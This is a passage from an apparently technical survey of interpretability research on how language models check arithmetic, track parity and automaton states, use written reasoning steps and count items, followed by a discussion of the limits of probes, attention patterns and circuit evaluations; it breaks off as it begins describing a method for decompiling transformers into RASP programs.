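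The choice of positions probably matters. The model predicts the second digit at the position of the first, so after "5 + 8 = 1" the vector should contain the expected 3. Adding this vector at the position of the written 6 puts the expected digit where the consistency heads can read it. Similar interventions greatly improved the mathematics model and Phi-3-Mini but helped Llama-3.2-3B less. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to the simplicity of their method. Llama also doesn't split these numbers into digits, so it never predicts the second digit separately.

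The intervention shows that the models can use the correct result if it arrives early enough. But timing may not be the only obstacle, because layers above 22 could in principle compare the finished result with the written one before the model answers. Comparing the models doesn't resolve this. The probe decoded the correct total with some accuracy in the middle layers of Phi-3-Mini, which detected the most repeated errors, but it also had moderate success in the middle layers of the mathematics model, which detected the fewest.

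*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that information about a model's own mistakes also appears late in the network. Probes trained to predict whether a model's answer was right performed close to chance until about layer 15, then reached 80% to 90% accuracy in the final layers. Probes trained on isolated sums also worked on the steps of word problems, with up to 85% accuracy.

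The prompts in *The Validation Gap* favour surface comparison because they always state the total twice. They also cover only sums of two single-digit numbers, and all four models are small. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after being explicitly trained to do so, but better accuracy alone does not show that they had begun to recompute.

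### When there is no second total to compare

If a text contains only one total, a model has no other written total to compare it with. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (Zhong, Li and Lai, 2026) tested this situation with Jev, a TypeSafe model that selects from given options instead of writing text. For example, the candidate answers for 674 + 27 − 60 were 642, 639 and 644. The correct total is 641, so the model should reject all three.

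Jev's success depended on the form of the question. Zhong and colleagues either gave it the candidates as a menu, with "None" as a fourth option, or asked a separate true-or-false question about each candidate. They asked the true-or-false questions in two formats with the same wording. One used Jev's built-in type for yes-or-no judgements, and the other presented "true" and "false" as ordinary options.

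| Form of the question | Rejected all three wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Menu with "None" | 7% |
| "True" and "false" as ordinary options | 27% |
| Built-in yes-or-no type | 99% |

When the menu contained the correct answer, Jev chose it 99% of the time. It therefore had information about the sum but often failed to use it to reject menus that lacked the correct answer. Lowering the score "None" needed to be chosen raised correct rejections on new problems from 7% to 79%, and Jev still chose the correct answer 97% of the time when it was present.

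The 99% in the last row is evidence that a model can check a sum when the correct total isn't in the text. When the researchers supplied the correct total, all three formats reached 100%, as expected, because the check then only requires comparing written numbers. Without the total, even the built-in yes-or-no format became less reliable as the sums grew longer. With five operations, when none of the three candidates was right, it judged all three correctly only 66% of the time.

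These results show that a low rejection rate in one format is weak evidence that a model lacks the relevant partial result. Because they come only from Jev's answers and scores, they don't show how it checks. Qwen3.5-9B, which writes out its reasoning before answering, made no mistakes on the same arithmetic menus.

### A model that checks its own attempts

In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 28 from 20, 14 and 40. Checking a solution is supposed to mean comparing its result with the target. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on this puzzle with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct solutions and for keeping to a set format.

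After training, the model wrote one attempt after another in a fixed form. An attempt might end with "54 - 20 = 34 (not 28)" or "560 / 20 = 28 (this works)". The verdict is the choice between "not" and "this", so the researchers knew where to look for it. They traced the mechanism from both ends, starting with the components that favour one of these words and those that read the target number.

At the output end, they trained a linear probe in each layer to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. The probes were usually over 90% accurate after the first few layers. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activity. The researchers selected the vectors most similar to the probes' success and failure directions, then looked up the words that each vector makes more likely. For some of the success vectors, mainly in the second half of the model,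 these include "yes", "correctly" and "success". For failure vectors, they include "failed" and "not enough", often in Chinese.

Switching off the success vectors lowered the probability of "this" from 0.98 to between 0.51 and 0.70, depending on which published figure one uses, but "this" usually remained the most probable next word. These neurons therefore contribute to the verdict but don't fully determine it.

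At the input end, Lee and colleagues looked for attention heads that attend to the target number in the prompt when the model has just written the same number. They call these *previous-token heads*, meaning that they attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 gave at least 10% of their attention to the target.

The researchers then reran 300 puzzles that the model had solved and confirmed, this time without these heads. The model almost always failed to recognise its correct solutions and kept searching. Removing just three heads, all in layer 17, had nearly the same effect. It also reduced the activity of most of the leading success neurons to around zero or below. When the heads detect that the numbers match, they activate neurons that make the model more likely to judge a solution correct.

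The three heads are not a complete circuit, and other sets of heads also disable the check. Lee and colleagues list seven sets, which they found by ranking the heads in different ways. All seven include head 14 in layer 17 and at least one of the other two heads, so this layer seems central, with some redundancy.

One published output illustrates the limits of this surface comparison. The model had to make 46 from 3, 87 and 38. It tried 87 − 38 − 3, which is 46, but miscalculated the result as 113 and wrote "(not 46)". It correctly compared 113 with the target, but rejected a valid solution because of the arithmetic error.

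Lee and colleagues found similar components in Qwen2.5-3B before reinforcement learning, using a prompt with five worked examples. Removing the previous-token heads again disrupted nearly all checks, if we count cases where the model first rejected a correct solution and later accepted it. Removing only the three heads was less effective. They suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads.

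They also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model. It had similar success and failure vectors, but disrupting nearly all its checks required removing 351 of its 1,920 heads. Even then, the effect was mostly temporary. The model would label a correct solution as wrong, then write "Wait" and accept it. Removing 18% of a model's heads is too crude to isolate a mechanism, and the recovery suggests a larger circuit is involved. With a stricter threshold for choosing heads, removing them disabled the check permanently in only 0.4% of cases and temporarily in 25%.

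In Countdown, the prompt contains the number that a correct attempt must match. Lee and colleagues point out that many other tasks instead require checking an answer against general knowledge, which their experiments do not cover.

### Are the sums themselves computed piecewise?

Someone adding on paper works column by column and carries digits, so each column gives a partial result. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found a different process in four pretrained models, including Llama 3 8B, using short problems such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number is a single token.

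Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy information about the two numbers and the operator to the last position. MLPs in the middle and late layers then produce the answer there. In Llama 3 8B, a linear probe could decode the answer only from layer 16 onwards. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for the model to compute correctly.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of a single operand, such as whether it is even, and often supply information to later layers instead of raising the scores of particular answers. Nikankin and colleagues call the combination a *bag of heuristics*.

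An invented example shows how imprecise rules can give an exact answer. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, a second raises the scores of results that end in 8, and a third raises the scores of results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two rules, and of these only 158 fits the third. Each neuron raises the scores of many numbers, but the correct answer, 158, gets the largest total increase.

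The researchers assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern. When they removed all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fit it fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell by less. The account predicts a partial drop, because the remaining neurons still favour the correct answer. Removing neurons for several patterns that fit the same problem reduced accuracy much more.

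The model first pools the two numbers at the last position. It then computes intermediate values that describe properties of the numbers or the answer, such as the answer's range, rather than the sums of individual columns, so it is piecewise in a different sense from column addition. The 2-SAT model is similar in that its neurons test possible assignments rather than parts of the formula. But in both cases researchers can identify the intermediate values and change the output by interfering with them, which is evidence against purely holistic judgement.

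Nikankin and colleagues caution that models which read numbers digit by digit might work differently. The Qwen-2.5 models in *The Validation Gap* do read numbers this way, so the bag of heuristics may not describe how they add.

The 2024 study mostly used bare equations, but many real calculations appear in sentences or programs. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same problems written in symbols, as word problems and as Python code. They ranked the neurons by causal effect in each format, then looked for those that ranked highly in all three.

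The three sets overlapped most when the researchers kept only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. They then replaced the activity of all late-layer MLP neurons outside the shared set with average values. For addition and subtraction, shared sets drawn from the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer preserved nearly all of the score for the correct answer. Averaging out only the shared neurons quickly reduced that score, while averaging out random neurons had little effect. The models therefore use many of the same late-layer MLP neurons whether a sum appears in symbols, words or code. This finding doesn't extend to attention or the earlier layers, which the researchers left intact.

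Naganna and colleagues also copied the activity of the shared neurons from a format where a model had solved a problem into one where it had failed. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. But a successful run already contains the answer, so the correction does not show where the failed run went wrong.

The same neurons may also follow different rules in different formats. In Llama 3 8B, an average of only 30.6% of the shared neurons across the four operations fell into exactly the same families of patterns in all three formats. For addition, the figure was 53.9%. The average overlap between two formats was 0.75, so most of the other neurons kept some of their patterns.

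The study also independently supports the delay that Bertolazzi and colleagues described. In all three formats, a probe on Llama-3.2-3B could not read the correct answer more than half of the time until layer 18 of 28. The consistency heads that Bertolazzi and colleagues patched in the instruction-tuned version of this model are earlier, in layers 4 to 10.

Long additions give some behavioural evidence of column-by-column work. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examined carrying mistakes in sums of around 75 digits. The study focused on one class of carries, which it calls close carries and which occur in about a fifth of the columns. It assumed that a model has the same chance p of an error at each one, whatever happened before, so that the probability of exactly k correct close carries before the first error is

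(1 − p)ᵏ p

This formula often matched the observed mistakes, as expected if models handle the carries separately. But a model writes a 75-digit answer over many steps, running the whole network again for each new token. The separation may therefore come from writing the answer piece by piece, so it is weak evidence of how the network computes a short sum in a single pass.

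## Writing the steps out: how generated text changes the mechanism

A model can write down intermediate results before it gives a verdict, which researchers call *chain of thought*. Each written token takes a new run of the network, which can read the tokens from earlier runs. Within one run, updating a strict running state takes one layer per token, so the number of layers limits the number of updates. Writing avoids this limit because the top layer's result becomes a token that the next run reads at the bottom layer, with all the layers available again for the next update. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) makes this point about counting. A transformer computes the vectors at all positions in parallel, so a single run lacks the sequential depth to count items one by one.

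For the bit string 10110100, a model could write the parity after each bit:

| Step | New bit | Last written parity | Model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | odd |
| 2 | 0 | odd | odd |
| 3 | 1 | odd | even |
| 4 | 1 | even | odd |
| 5 | 0 | odd | odd |
| 6 | 1 | odd | even |
| 7 | 0 | even | even |
| 8 | 0 | even | even |

A strict running state needs seven layers for this string without written steps, but one layer is enough for each step if the model writes them out. Attention then only has to retrieve the new bit and the previous parity, and the MLP combines the two. If odd counts as 1 and even as 0, the average of the two retrieved values is 0, ½ or 1, and the new parity is odd only if the average is ½. Flipping a bit moves this average by ½ however long the string is, whereas its effect on an average over the whole string shrinks as the string grows. However, the model has to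 generate eight tokens instead of one. It also has to find the right bit at every step, which may fail in long strings.

The model could write a correct list of parities and still reach its verdict by counting the 1s in the original string. An experimenter can test this by changing the fourth parity from odd to even and letting the model continue. If the model uses its written steps, the remaining parities will be even, odd, odd and odd, and it will reject a valid string. If it relies on the original string, its verdict will stay the same.

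### False states in the written steps

In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) made this kind of change in GPT-2-style transformers they had trained to track a state with 60 possible values. In the hardest of the three tasks, these values were the even permutations of five objects. The model read all the inputs, then wrote out the state reached after each one.

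The model still predicted the next state almost perfectly when the researchers falsified an earlier written state, but its accuracy fell to 0.017 when they falsified the latest one. The model therefore depends on the last state it wrote and hardly at all on earlier ones, as it would if it were keeping a running state. Li and colleagues had found no running state in transformers that tracked shuffled objects in a single pass.

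The score of 0.017 leaves open whether the model correctly updated the false state or broke down and guessed. Correct updates would always give wrong answers in these tasks and score 0, while guessing would score 1/60, or about 0.017.

Other evidence suggests that the model updates the state correctly. Activation patching showed that the update happens mainly in the first MLP, at the position of the current input, and in the late MLPs, at the position of the last written state. There are 3,600 combinations of state and input, and 60 of them lead to each new state. The late neurons tend to respond to combinations with the same outcome. In parity, this would mean that the same neurons respond to "odd, then 1" and "even, then 0". Zhang and colleagues could match 90% of the neurons in the most important MLP to a single resulting state each, although only about 15.5% responded to exactly the right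 combinations.

They also trained a model on sequences in which the latest written state was false. Its accuracy on them rose to 0.896, and a probe could read the true previous state at the last position until the final MLP. The researchers suggest that the model retrieves this state from its own activations at an earlier position. If so, the model computes from a true value that appears nowhere in the text, and written steps can be a poor record of the computation even when the answer is right.

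Writing out the steps did not make the models reliable on strings longer than those they were trained on. Models trained on strings of up to 20 inputs were 99% accurate at 20 inputs, 87% at 22, 24% at 24 and 0% at 30. The update is the same at every length, so the models may have failed to retrieve the right input.

### Why supervised steps make parity learnable

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) studies a version of parity in which only k of the d bits count, and the model has to learn which ones. When k is a fixed fraction of d, there are exponentially many possible subsets, and their parities are uncorrelated. The gradient used to update the weights is therefore almost the same whichever subset is correct.

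Kim and Suzuki prove that a model trained only on final answers needs many updates, and exponentially many if the training set is exponentially large. The proof assumes small, worst-case errors in the gradient. It doesn't explain why the parity of a whole string is hard to learn, because that task has no hidden subset.

In the version with written steps, the relevant bits form the bottom of a binary tree, and the training data include the parity at every higher node. If all eight bits of 10110100 are relevant, the seven written values are the parities of the four pairs, the two halves and the whole string. These steps combine the bits in a tree rather than updating a running state.

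To see why these steps help, code the two bit values as +1 and −1, so that the parity of two bits is their product. If step m is the parity of the values at positions a and b, then

xₘ · xₐ · x_b = 1

in every training example. For a wrong pair of positions, the product is −1 about as often as +1, and its average over n examples is only around 1/√n. Attention starts out uniform, so the gradient for each step contains the averages for all pairs, and the correct pair stands out. With slightly more than d² examples, a single large update is enough to focus each step's attention on the right two positions.

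This result assumes *teacher forcing*, in which the model sees the correct earlier steps during training instead of its own. Without it, mistakes in early steps cause mistakes in later ones. Kim and Suzuki show that the model can still learn in log₂ k updates without teacher forcing if a filter blocks steps that build on uninformative ones. In their experiment with 64 bits, 32 of which affected the answer, a model trained on final answers alone learned nothing, while models trained with either teacher forcing or the filter learned the task. A model that built on its own steps without a filter improved on the steps but never on the final answer.

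The proof's assumptions make learning easier than it would be in practice. The MLP already computes the parity of two values, attention depends only on position, and someone who knows the hidden subset has to supply the steps.

### Moving the steps back inside

In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) first train a model to write its steps and then remove them. For hidden parity, the steps are the k running parities of the relevant bits. The model initially writes all of them. The researchers then drop the first from the training data, then the second, and so on, until the model has to give the final parity immediately after the string.

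They prove that this works for a simplified one-layer transformer whose answer is

σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d)

where the bits are 0 or 1, and σ is a fixed function that returns 0 for even whole numbers and 1 for odd ones. At first the model has to output the parity of one relevant bit, so it only needs to find that bit. Each time the researchers drop a step, the new target includes one more bit. By the end, the model in effect counts the 1s among the relevant bits and looks up whether the count is odd.

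Pooling inside the model has thus replaced the running state written in the generated text. This is consistent with the proof that one layer cannot compute parity at all lengths, because the number of bits here is fixed and σ supplies an answer for every possible count.

Tsilivis and colleagues also trained ordinary four-layer transformers to follow automata for 15 to 25 steps, with 30 runs per setting. Training on final states alone failed, and training with written steps succeeded. Gradually removing the steps often produced models with over 95% accuracy, and this sometimes worked even with one layer. At the same total number of weights, wider models succeeded more often than deeper ones. If the models had converted each written step into a layer, greater depth should have helped more.

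The models without written steps did much worse when the researchers changed the input distribution so that the sums were unusually high or low. Models that wrote their steps were hardly affected. The drop in accuracy fits a model that has learned to look up totals, like the Sum + Modulo program, since unusual totals would have been rare in its training. These experiments measured only accuracy, so they don't establish which shortcut the models use.

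### Steps in vectors instead of words

Some models feed their own activation vectors back in as input without turning them into words. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) examines small transformers trained with CODI, a method that teaches one model both to write its steps and to replace them with a fixed number of vectors. The paper's main model has three layers and produces six vectors before the answer.

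The task was to update a number with each input x:

new state = old state · x + 1 (mod 50)

For the inputs 3, 4 and 7, the state starts at 3, becomes 3 · 4 + 1 = 13, and ends at 13 · 7 + 1 = 92, which leaves a remainder of 42 when divided by 50. The researchers call this a two-hop problem, and 13 is its only intermediate state.

A probe could read the intermediate state in all six vectors. The last input, 7 in this example, went directly to the answer position, where the model combined it with the intermediate state. After corrupting the second input, Liang and Pan restored all the answers by patching in correct activations at the marker before the first vector. Patching the first vector restored about 80%, and patching the second restored about 70% in the earlier layers, but patching later vectors restored none.

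The later vectors therefore contained the intermediate state, but repairing one of them did not help. They may still have some influence, since accuracy remained high when the answer position could attend to only one of the first four vectors and not to the markers around them. The repair may have failed because the vectors hold redundant copies, so the answer position still reads the corrupted value from an earlier vector after a late one is patched.

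On longer problems, most of the intermediate states were missing:

| Problem | Intermediate states readable in the vectors |
|---|---|
| Two hops | The only one |
| Three hops | Both |
| Four to 31 hops | The last one, sometimes the last two |
| Long problems with a prime number, such as 41, in place of 50 | None, and accuracy drops sharply |

With 31 hops, raising the number of vectors to 20 did not produce a fuller chain.

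Liang and Pan explain the difference between 50 and prime numbers by how much information an update destroys. If the input is 10, the new state can only be 1, 11, 21, 31 or 41, so the model needs only the old state's remainder after division by 5. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 merge old states in this way. The answer then depends mostly on the last few inputs, so the model can do well without the full chain. With a prime number, no input merges states, so every earlier input still matters.

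The researchers found the same pattern in a second task, where they could set directly how many updates merge states. This supports their explanation, but all the models were small and trained the same way. A model that reasons in vectors may therefore have room for every step and still compute only the last ones.

### Written counts in pretrained models

Most of the evidence from pretrained models comes from counting tasks. *Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) showed seven models letters one at a time and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. This is a verification task, with the two letters as the possible verdicts. In a typical trial, one letter appeared 22 times and the other 18.

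When the models answered directly, they mostly did no better than guessing, and the last few letters influenced their answers far more than the rest. When they reasoned in writing first, all positions had almost equal influence, yet attention from the answer position to the original letters was still concentrated at the two ends of the sequence. In the trials the researchers examined closely, the model relisted the letters, wrote down intermediate counts, and then attended to those counts when answering.

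Xue and colleagues conclude that writing out the steps creates a count that is absent when the model answers directly. The attention patterns fit this conclusion, but they come from selected trials, and attention alone doesn't show that the answer depends on the written counts.

A model can also split a long list into parts short enough for single-pass counting. For example, it might split a list of 40 apples into four lists of ten and write a count for each. Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested this strategy in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*. Using mechanistic analysis that included causal tests, they found that the model stores each part's count at the last item of that part. Specialised attention heads carry these counts to the intermediate steps, and the model adds them up at the end. The researchers report that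 the strategy gives high accuracy on lists that models otherwise count badly.

The final step pools partial results rather than single items. If the account is right, replacing one part's stored count with one that is two higher should raise the total by two.

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder case, in which the items are records about cities scattered through a long text. Across twelve pairs of models or settings, reasoning in writing raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points. The paper examines two models in detail, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. When these models answer directly, attention heads at the answer position gather information from many records at once, which the paper calls *broad retrieval*. When they write first, certain heads attend mainly to the next record just before the model lists it, which the paper calls *targeted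 retrieval*.

Several interventions tested which parts of the process matter:

| Intervention | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted heads ablated: rise in wrong next items | 60 points | 80 points |
| Random heads ablated: rise in wrong next items | 10 points | 6.7 points |
| Targeted heads ablated: rise in wrong totals | 100 points | 100 points |
| Random heads ablated: rise in wrong totals | 36.7 points | 56.7 points |
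| Activations at the original records set to zero: correct totals | 97% | 70% |
| Activations at the written list set to zero: correct totals | 1% | 15% |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence that the models use what they wrote. Both tests used the same written list. Removing the original records at the final step did not change accuracy, while removing the list almost always led to a wrong total. The ablations also link the targeted heads to finding the next record, although removing random heads also made many totals wrong.

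Shan and colleagues then tested whether the model keeps a count as it writes. In unnumbered lists, they replaced the activations at one item with those from the next. For example, when they replaced the third item's activations with the fourth's, the model skipped the fourth record and continued with the fifth. This kind of jump happened in 24 of 30 trials with Qwen and 21 of 30 with Gemma. In nearly all of these trials, the item after the jump also followed the new order without another replacement.

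The pasted activations therefore control where the model continues. But Shan and colleagues note that these activations contain the record's content as well as its number. The model might look up whatever follows that record in the text without tracking how many records it has listed.

The researchers also report that written lists produce more compact representations. They assigned each activation vector to the item number whose average vector was closest. In Qwen, this gave the correct number for 98% of written items but only 46% of the original records. However, the written lists in this comparison were numbered, which makes the item number much easier to recover. The patching experiment used unnumbered lists, so it is better evidence that something in the activations tracks progress.

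Writing the steps out doesn't remove all errors, because each lookup can still fail. If each lookup independently has a 1% chance of failing, the model will list 20 records without an error about 82% of the time. This may be why accuracy still falls when a long text contains many records.

Shan and colleagues also trained two four-layer transformers to count characters. The one that listed each occurrence before answering reached 95% accuracy and developed targeted heads, while the one that answered directly reached 21% and developed broad heads. Training on written lists can therefore produce targeted retrieval without the special training that reasoning models receive.

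### Familiar pieces of a computation

*Faith and Fate* (2023), an influential paper that predates these studies, gave a different account of multi-step answers. It proposed that transformers largely match pieces of a computation to pieces they have seen in training, instead of learning a general procedure. The researchers grouped each step in a model's answer with everything it depended on, then counted how often that whole piece occurred in the training data. Pieces from correct answers were more common there than pieces from wrong ones. The paper concludes that pattern matching may explain the correct answers, but this correlation can't rule out other causes.

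Zhang and colleagues' results limit this claim. For the fourth parity of 10110100, the relevant piece would include the first four bits and the three parities before it. If a model had to recognise the whole piece, falsifying any of those three parities should disturb the fourth. In Zhang and colleagues' models, falsifying states before the latest one had almost no effect. They also divided the possible inputs into groups and used only one group in each training sequence. The transformers still made no errors on test sequences that mixed the groups, so the models could combine steps in ways they had not seen in training.

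The models had, however, seen every step in training, so each may have learned a table of 3,600 state updates and applied it repeatedly. If so, matching still explains the individual steps, but the written state lets the model chain them in new orders. The patched lists in the study by Shan and colleagues suggest that pretrained models can also continue from a state that doesn't fit the preceding text, which is hard to explain as recognising a familiar sequence.

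The claim holds up better for models that answer without writing out the steps. When Tsilivis and colleagues removed the written steps, accuracy depended much more on how closely the test strings resembled the training strings. Looking up a total and matching pieces of a computation are different shortcuts, but both can give correct answers on familiar strings without a procedure that works for all strings.

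## What the tests can and cannot establish

When a probe can read a partial result from a model's activations, researchers often delete the direction the probe relies on and check whether accuracy falls. Jiang shows that either outcome can be misleading.

### Why deleting one direction proves little

Suppose a model stores a bit y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). If later layers use the second copy, accuracy stays the same, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need y. If later layers use the first copy, accuracy drops even though y is still available. This drop is evidence that later layers read the deleted direction, but it doesn't show how the model would perform without y.

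Training a new probe on the altered activations after the deletion can reveal the second copy. Jiang did this with five kinds of small network, including transformers, on parity, bracket depth and the order of three shuffled objects. In transformers that report bracket depth, probe accuracy after the first layer was 1.000 before and after the deletion. Across all tasks, networks and training runs, the new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases.

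Jiang therefore kept fitting a probe and deleting its direction until a new probe did no better than guessing or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. The table shows the effect of deleting all these directions from the transformers while they ran. A drop of 1 means the model's accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

| Task | Accuracy of a new probe (guessing) | Drop, probe directions | Drop, as many random directions |
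|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.66 (0.50) | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Three shuffled objects | 0.19 (0.17) | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Bracket depth | 0.31 (0.09) | 0.93 | 0.59 |

Deleting one direction had caused a drop of at most 4.9% on the first two tasks, which made the information look almost irrelevant. However, an appendix gives larger single-direction drops for parity, including 32% for the transformer, so the size of that effect is uncertain. For bracket depth, removing 100 random directions is itself destructive. Removing 32 gives a clearer contrast, with 0.83 for the probe's directions and 0.04 for random ones.

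The parity result is less impressive than it looks. Jiang's models had to report the parity after every bit, and the deletion took place after the last layer, so it removed the answer just before the model gave it, which is bound to hurt performance. The bracket result is more informative because the deletion came after the first of four layers. Neither result identifies the mechanism that produced the deleted value.

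Even repeated deletion removes only information that a linear probe can detect. Jiang also tested Mamba, a type of network that updates a running summary instead of using attention. In one Mamba model trained on parity, deleting 23 directions after the last layer left new linear probes no better than chance, but the model still solved the task. There was no later layer to recompute the parity, so it must have survived in a form that linear probes could not detect.

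### Readable layers move with the task

The layer where a value becomes readable is not necessarily where the model computes it, though researchers sometimes treat it that way. A linear probe can read bracket depth from any layer that contains the counts of opening and closing brackets, even if the model has never subtracted one from the other. In Jiang's transformers, parity and the order of shuffled objects became readable gradually over the four layers, while bracket depth was readable almost perfectly after the first. In Mamba, parity became readable mainly at the last layer, and depth became readable more gradually than in the transformers. How readability changes across layers therefore depends on the task as well as the architecture.

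The layer where a probe works best may not be the one where deleting its direction does the most harm. In a pretrained 12-layer Pythia model that Jiang fine-tuned on bracket depth, the probe was most accurate at the last layer, but deleting its direction did the most harm four layers earlier. In a 24-layer version, the gap was 13 layers. Because each deletion removed only a single direction, these results show which layers are most fragile but not where the model computes the depth.

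Jiang also looked at the four attention heads in the first layer of the small bracket transformers. All four spread their attention almost evenly over the preceding brackets, with slightly more on recent ones, and none specialised in unmatched brackets. This fits pooling, in which the heads average over the tokens and the MLP computes the depth, but a search for a head that matches brackets would have found none.

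### Attention patterns that do not reveal the algorithm

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* explains why attention patterns can be uninformative. It studies models that continue strings containing several types of bracket, nested up to a fixed depth. The correct closing bracket depends on the type of the most recent bracket that is still open. One might expect a head to attend to this bracket, the top of the stack, and earlier researchers had reported such heads.

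The main theorem covers two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. If such a model predicts perfectly at every length, then under a mild technical condition its second layer must be *balanced*, meaning that the attention contributions of an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket cancel.

The proof inserts more and more completed pairs after the first bracket. The string [()()() needs a square closing bracket next, while (()()() needs a round one. Layer normalisation keeps the length of the combined vector fixed, so if each inserted pair left a trace in it, the first bracket's contribution would shrink towards zero as pairs were added, and the model could no longer tell the two strings apart.

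The balance condition barely constrains where attention goes. It requires only that the difference between the attention scores of two matching brackets is the same from every closing bracket. Uniform attention meets this condition because all the scores are equal. Completed pairs then cancel in the average, leaving one contribution for each open bracket, and a sufficiently large MLP can pick out the deepest open bracket. The researchers trained models with attention fixed to be uniform, and these models were over 99% accurate. Their attention maps would look the same on any other task, although the models still had to compute which brackets were open.

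The researchers trained two-layer models with one head per layer in the ordinary way, on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. Every model chose the correct closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most of their attention patterns did not resemble a stack. The researchers also compared 40 models that differed only in their random starting weights. On one string of 16 brackets, the average squared difference between two models' attention maps was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated maps. When the first layer could supply only each bracket's type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24, so the variation depends on how constrained the rest of the model is.

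A second theorem makes a similar point about weight matrices. One can approximate two transformers that compute different things by deleting different weights from a large enough random transformer, while keeping any one chosen matrix the same in both approximations. The theorem is weaker evidence about trained models, because it concerns very large random networks and shows only that such cases exist. But it does rule out any general guarantee that one can tell what a whole network computes from a single matrix.

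The theorem also suggests a better test, one that covers the whole model. If completed pairs have no lasting effect, adding some in front of a string should not change the model's later predictions. Models trained with a penalty for such changes did better on strings of 400 to 500 brackets.

### Circuits that miss the model's mistakes

Researchers usually call a circuit faithful if it behaves like the full model when they replace everything outside it, for example with average activations. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, asked whether such circuits also reproduce the model's mistakes. (They are not the group that falsified written states in chains of thought.)

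Their main task uses sentences such as "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", which should continue with "Sara". GPT-2 small assigned a higher probability to the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 test prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would match the model on over 99% of prompts while reproducing none of its errors. The loss-recovered measure used for the bracket classifier had a similar weakness.

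Zhang and colleagues avoided it by measuring agreement separately for the model's correct and incorrect answers. They tested circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand and others found by three automated methods, ACDC, Edge Pruning and EAP-IG. In the second task in the table, a small four-layer transformer predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

| Task | Circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
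|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Found by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Names | ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Names | Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| Names | EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Python | Found by hand | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Python | EAP-IG | 65.6% | 69.4% |

One possible explanation is that models tend to err on close calls, where a small inaccuracy in the circuit can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues compared the errors with correct answers that were equally close. The gap hardly changed for the names circuit found by hand, which agreed with the model on 94.9% of the correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. On multiple-choice science questions, however, much of the gap disappeared in some settings. One circuit in Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 54.9% of the errors and only 46.7% of the equally close correct answers.

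For the names task, the researchers also found some of the missing parts of the mechanism. They added attention heads at particular positions to the circuit found by hand, then tested the expanded circuit on 26,000 new prompts. It reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors, and biasing the original circuit towards the wrong name reproduced 20.4%.

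Some of the added heads carry information about the object in the sentence. Zhang and colleagues replaced this information with what the heads would have carried if the object had been "snack", which restored the correct name in 107 of the 137 errors that only the extended circuit had reproduced. So the object affects which name the model chooses, even though it is irrelevant to the correct answer. A circuit that omits this effect can do the task well and still be an incomplete account of the model.

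A model's errors are better evidence of how it works than its correct answers, because different algorithms can produce the same correct answer but make different errors. Matching verdicts were therefore weak evidence for Palumbo and colleagues' 2-SAT program. In the problems about Jane's apples, a model that recomputes the sum and one that compares the two totals would give the same verdict on a correct solution, but different verdicts when both totals contain the same error.

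Matching the model's errors is not enough either, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A verification task has only one wrong verdict for each string, so a circuit that always answers "valid" reproduces every case in which the model accepts an invalid string. A good explanation has to predict which invalid strings the model accepts and which it rejects. Zhang and colleagues did not study verification tasks, so the size of the gap is unknown for the circuits that check sums, which Bertolazzi and colleagues derived only from successful checks.

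### Turning a trained model into a short program

Even a complete circuit is only a list of components and connections, from which someone still has to work out the algorithm. In Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, the output is a program instead. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, and C-RASP, the counting language that predicts which rules transformers can extend to longer strings, belongs to it. The method has three steps:

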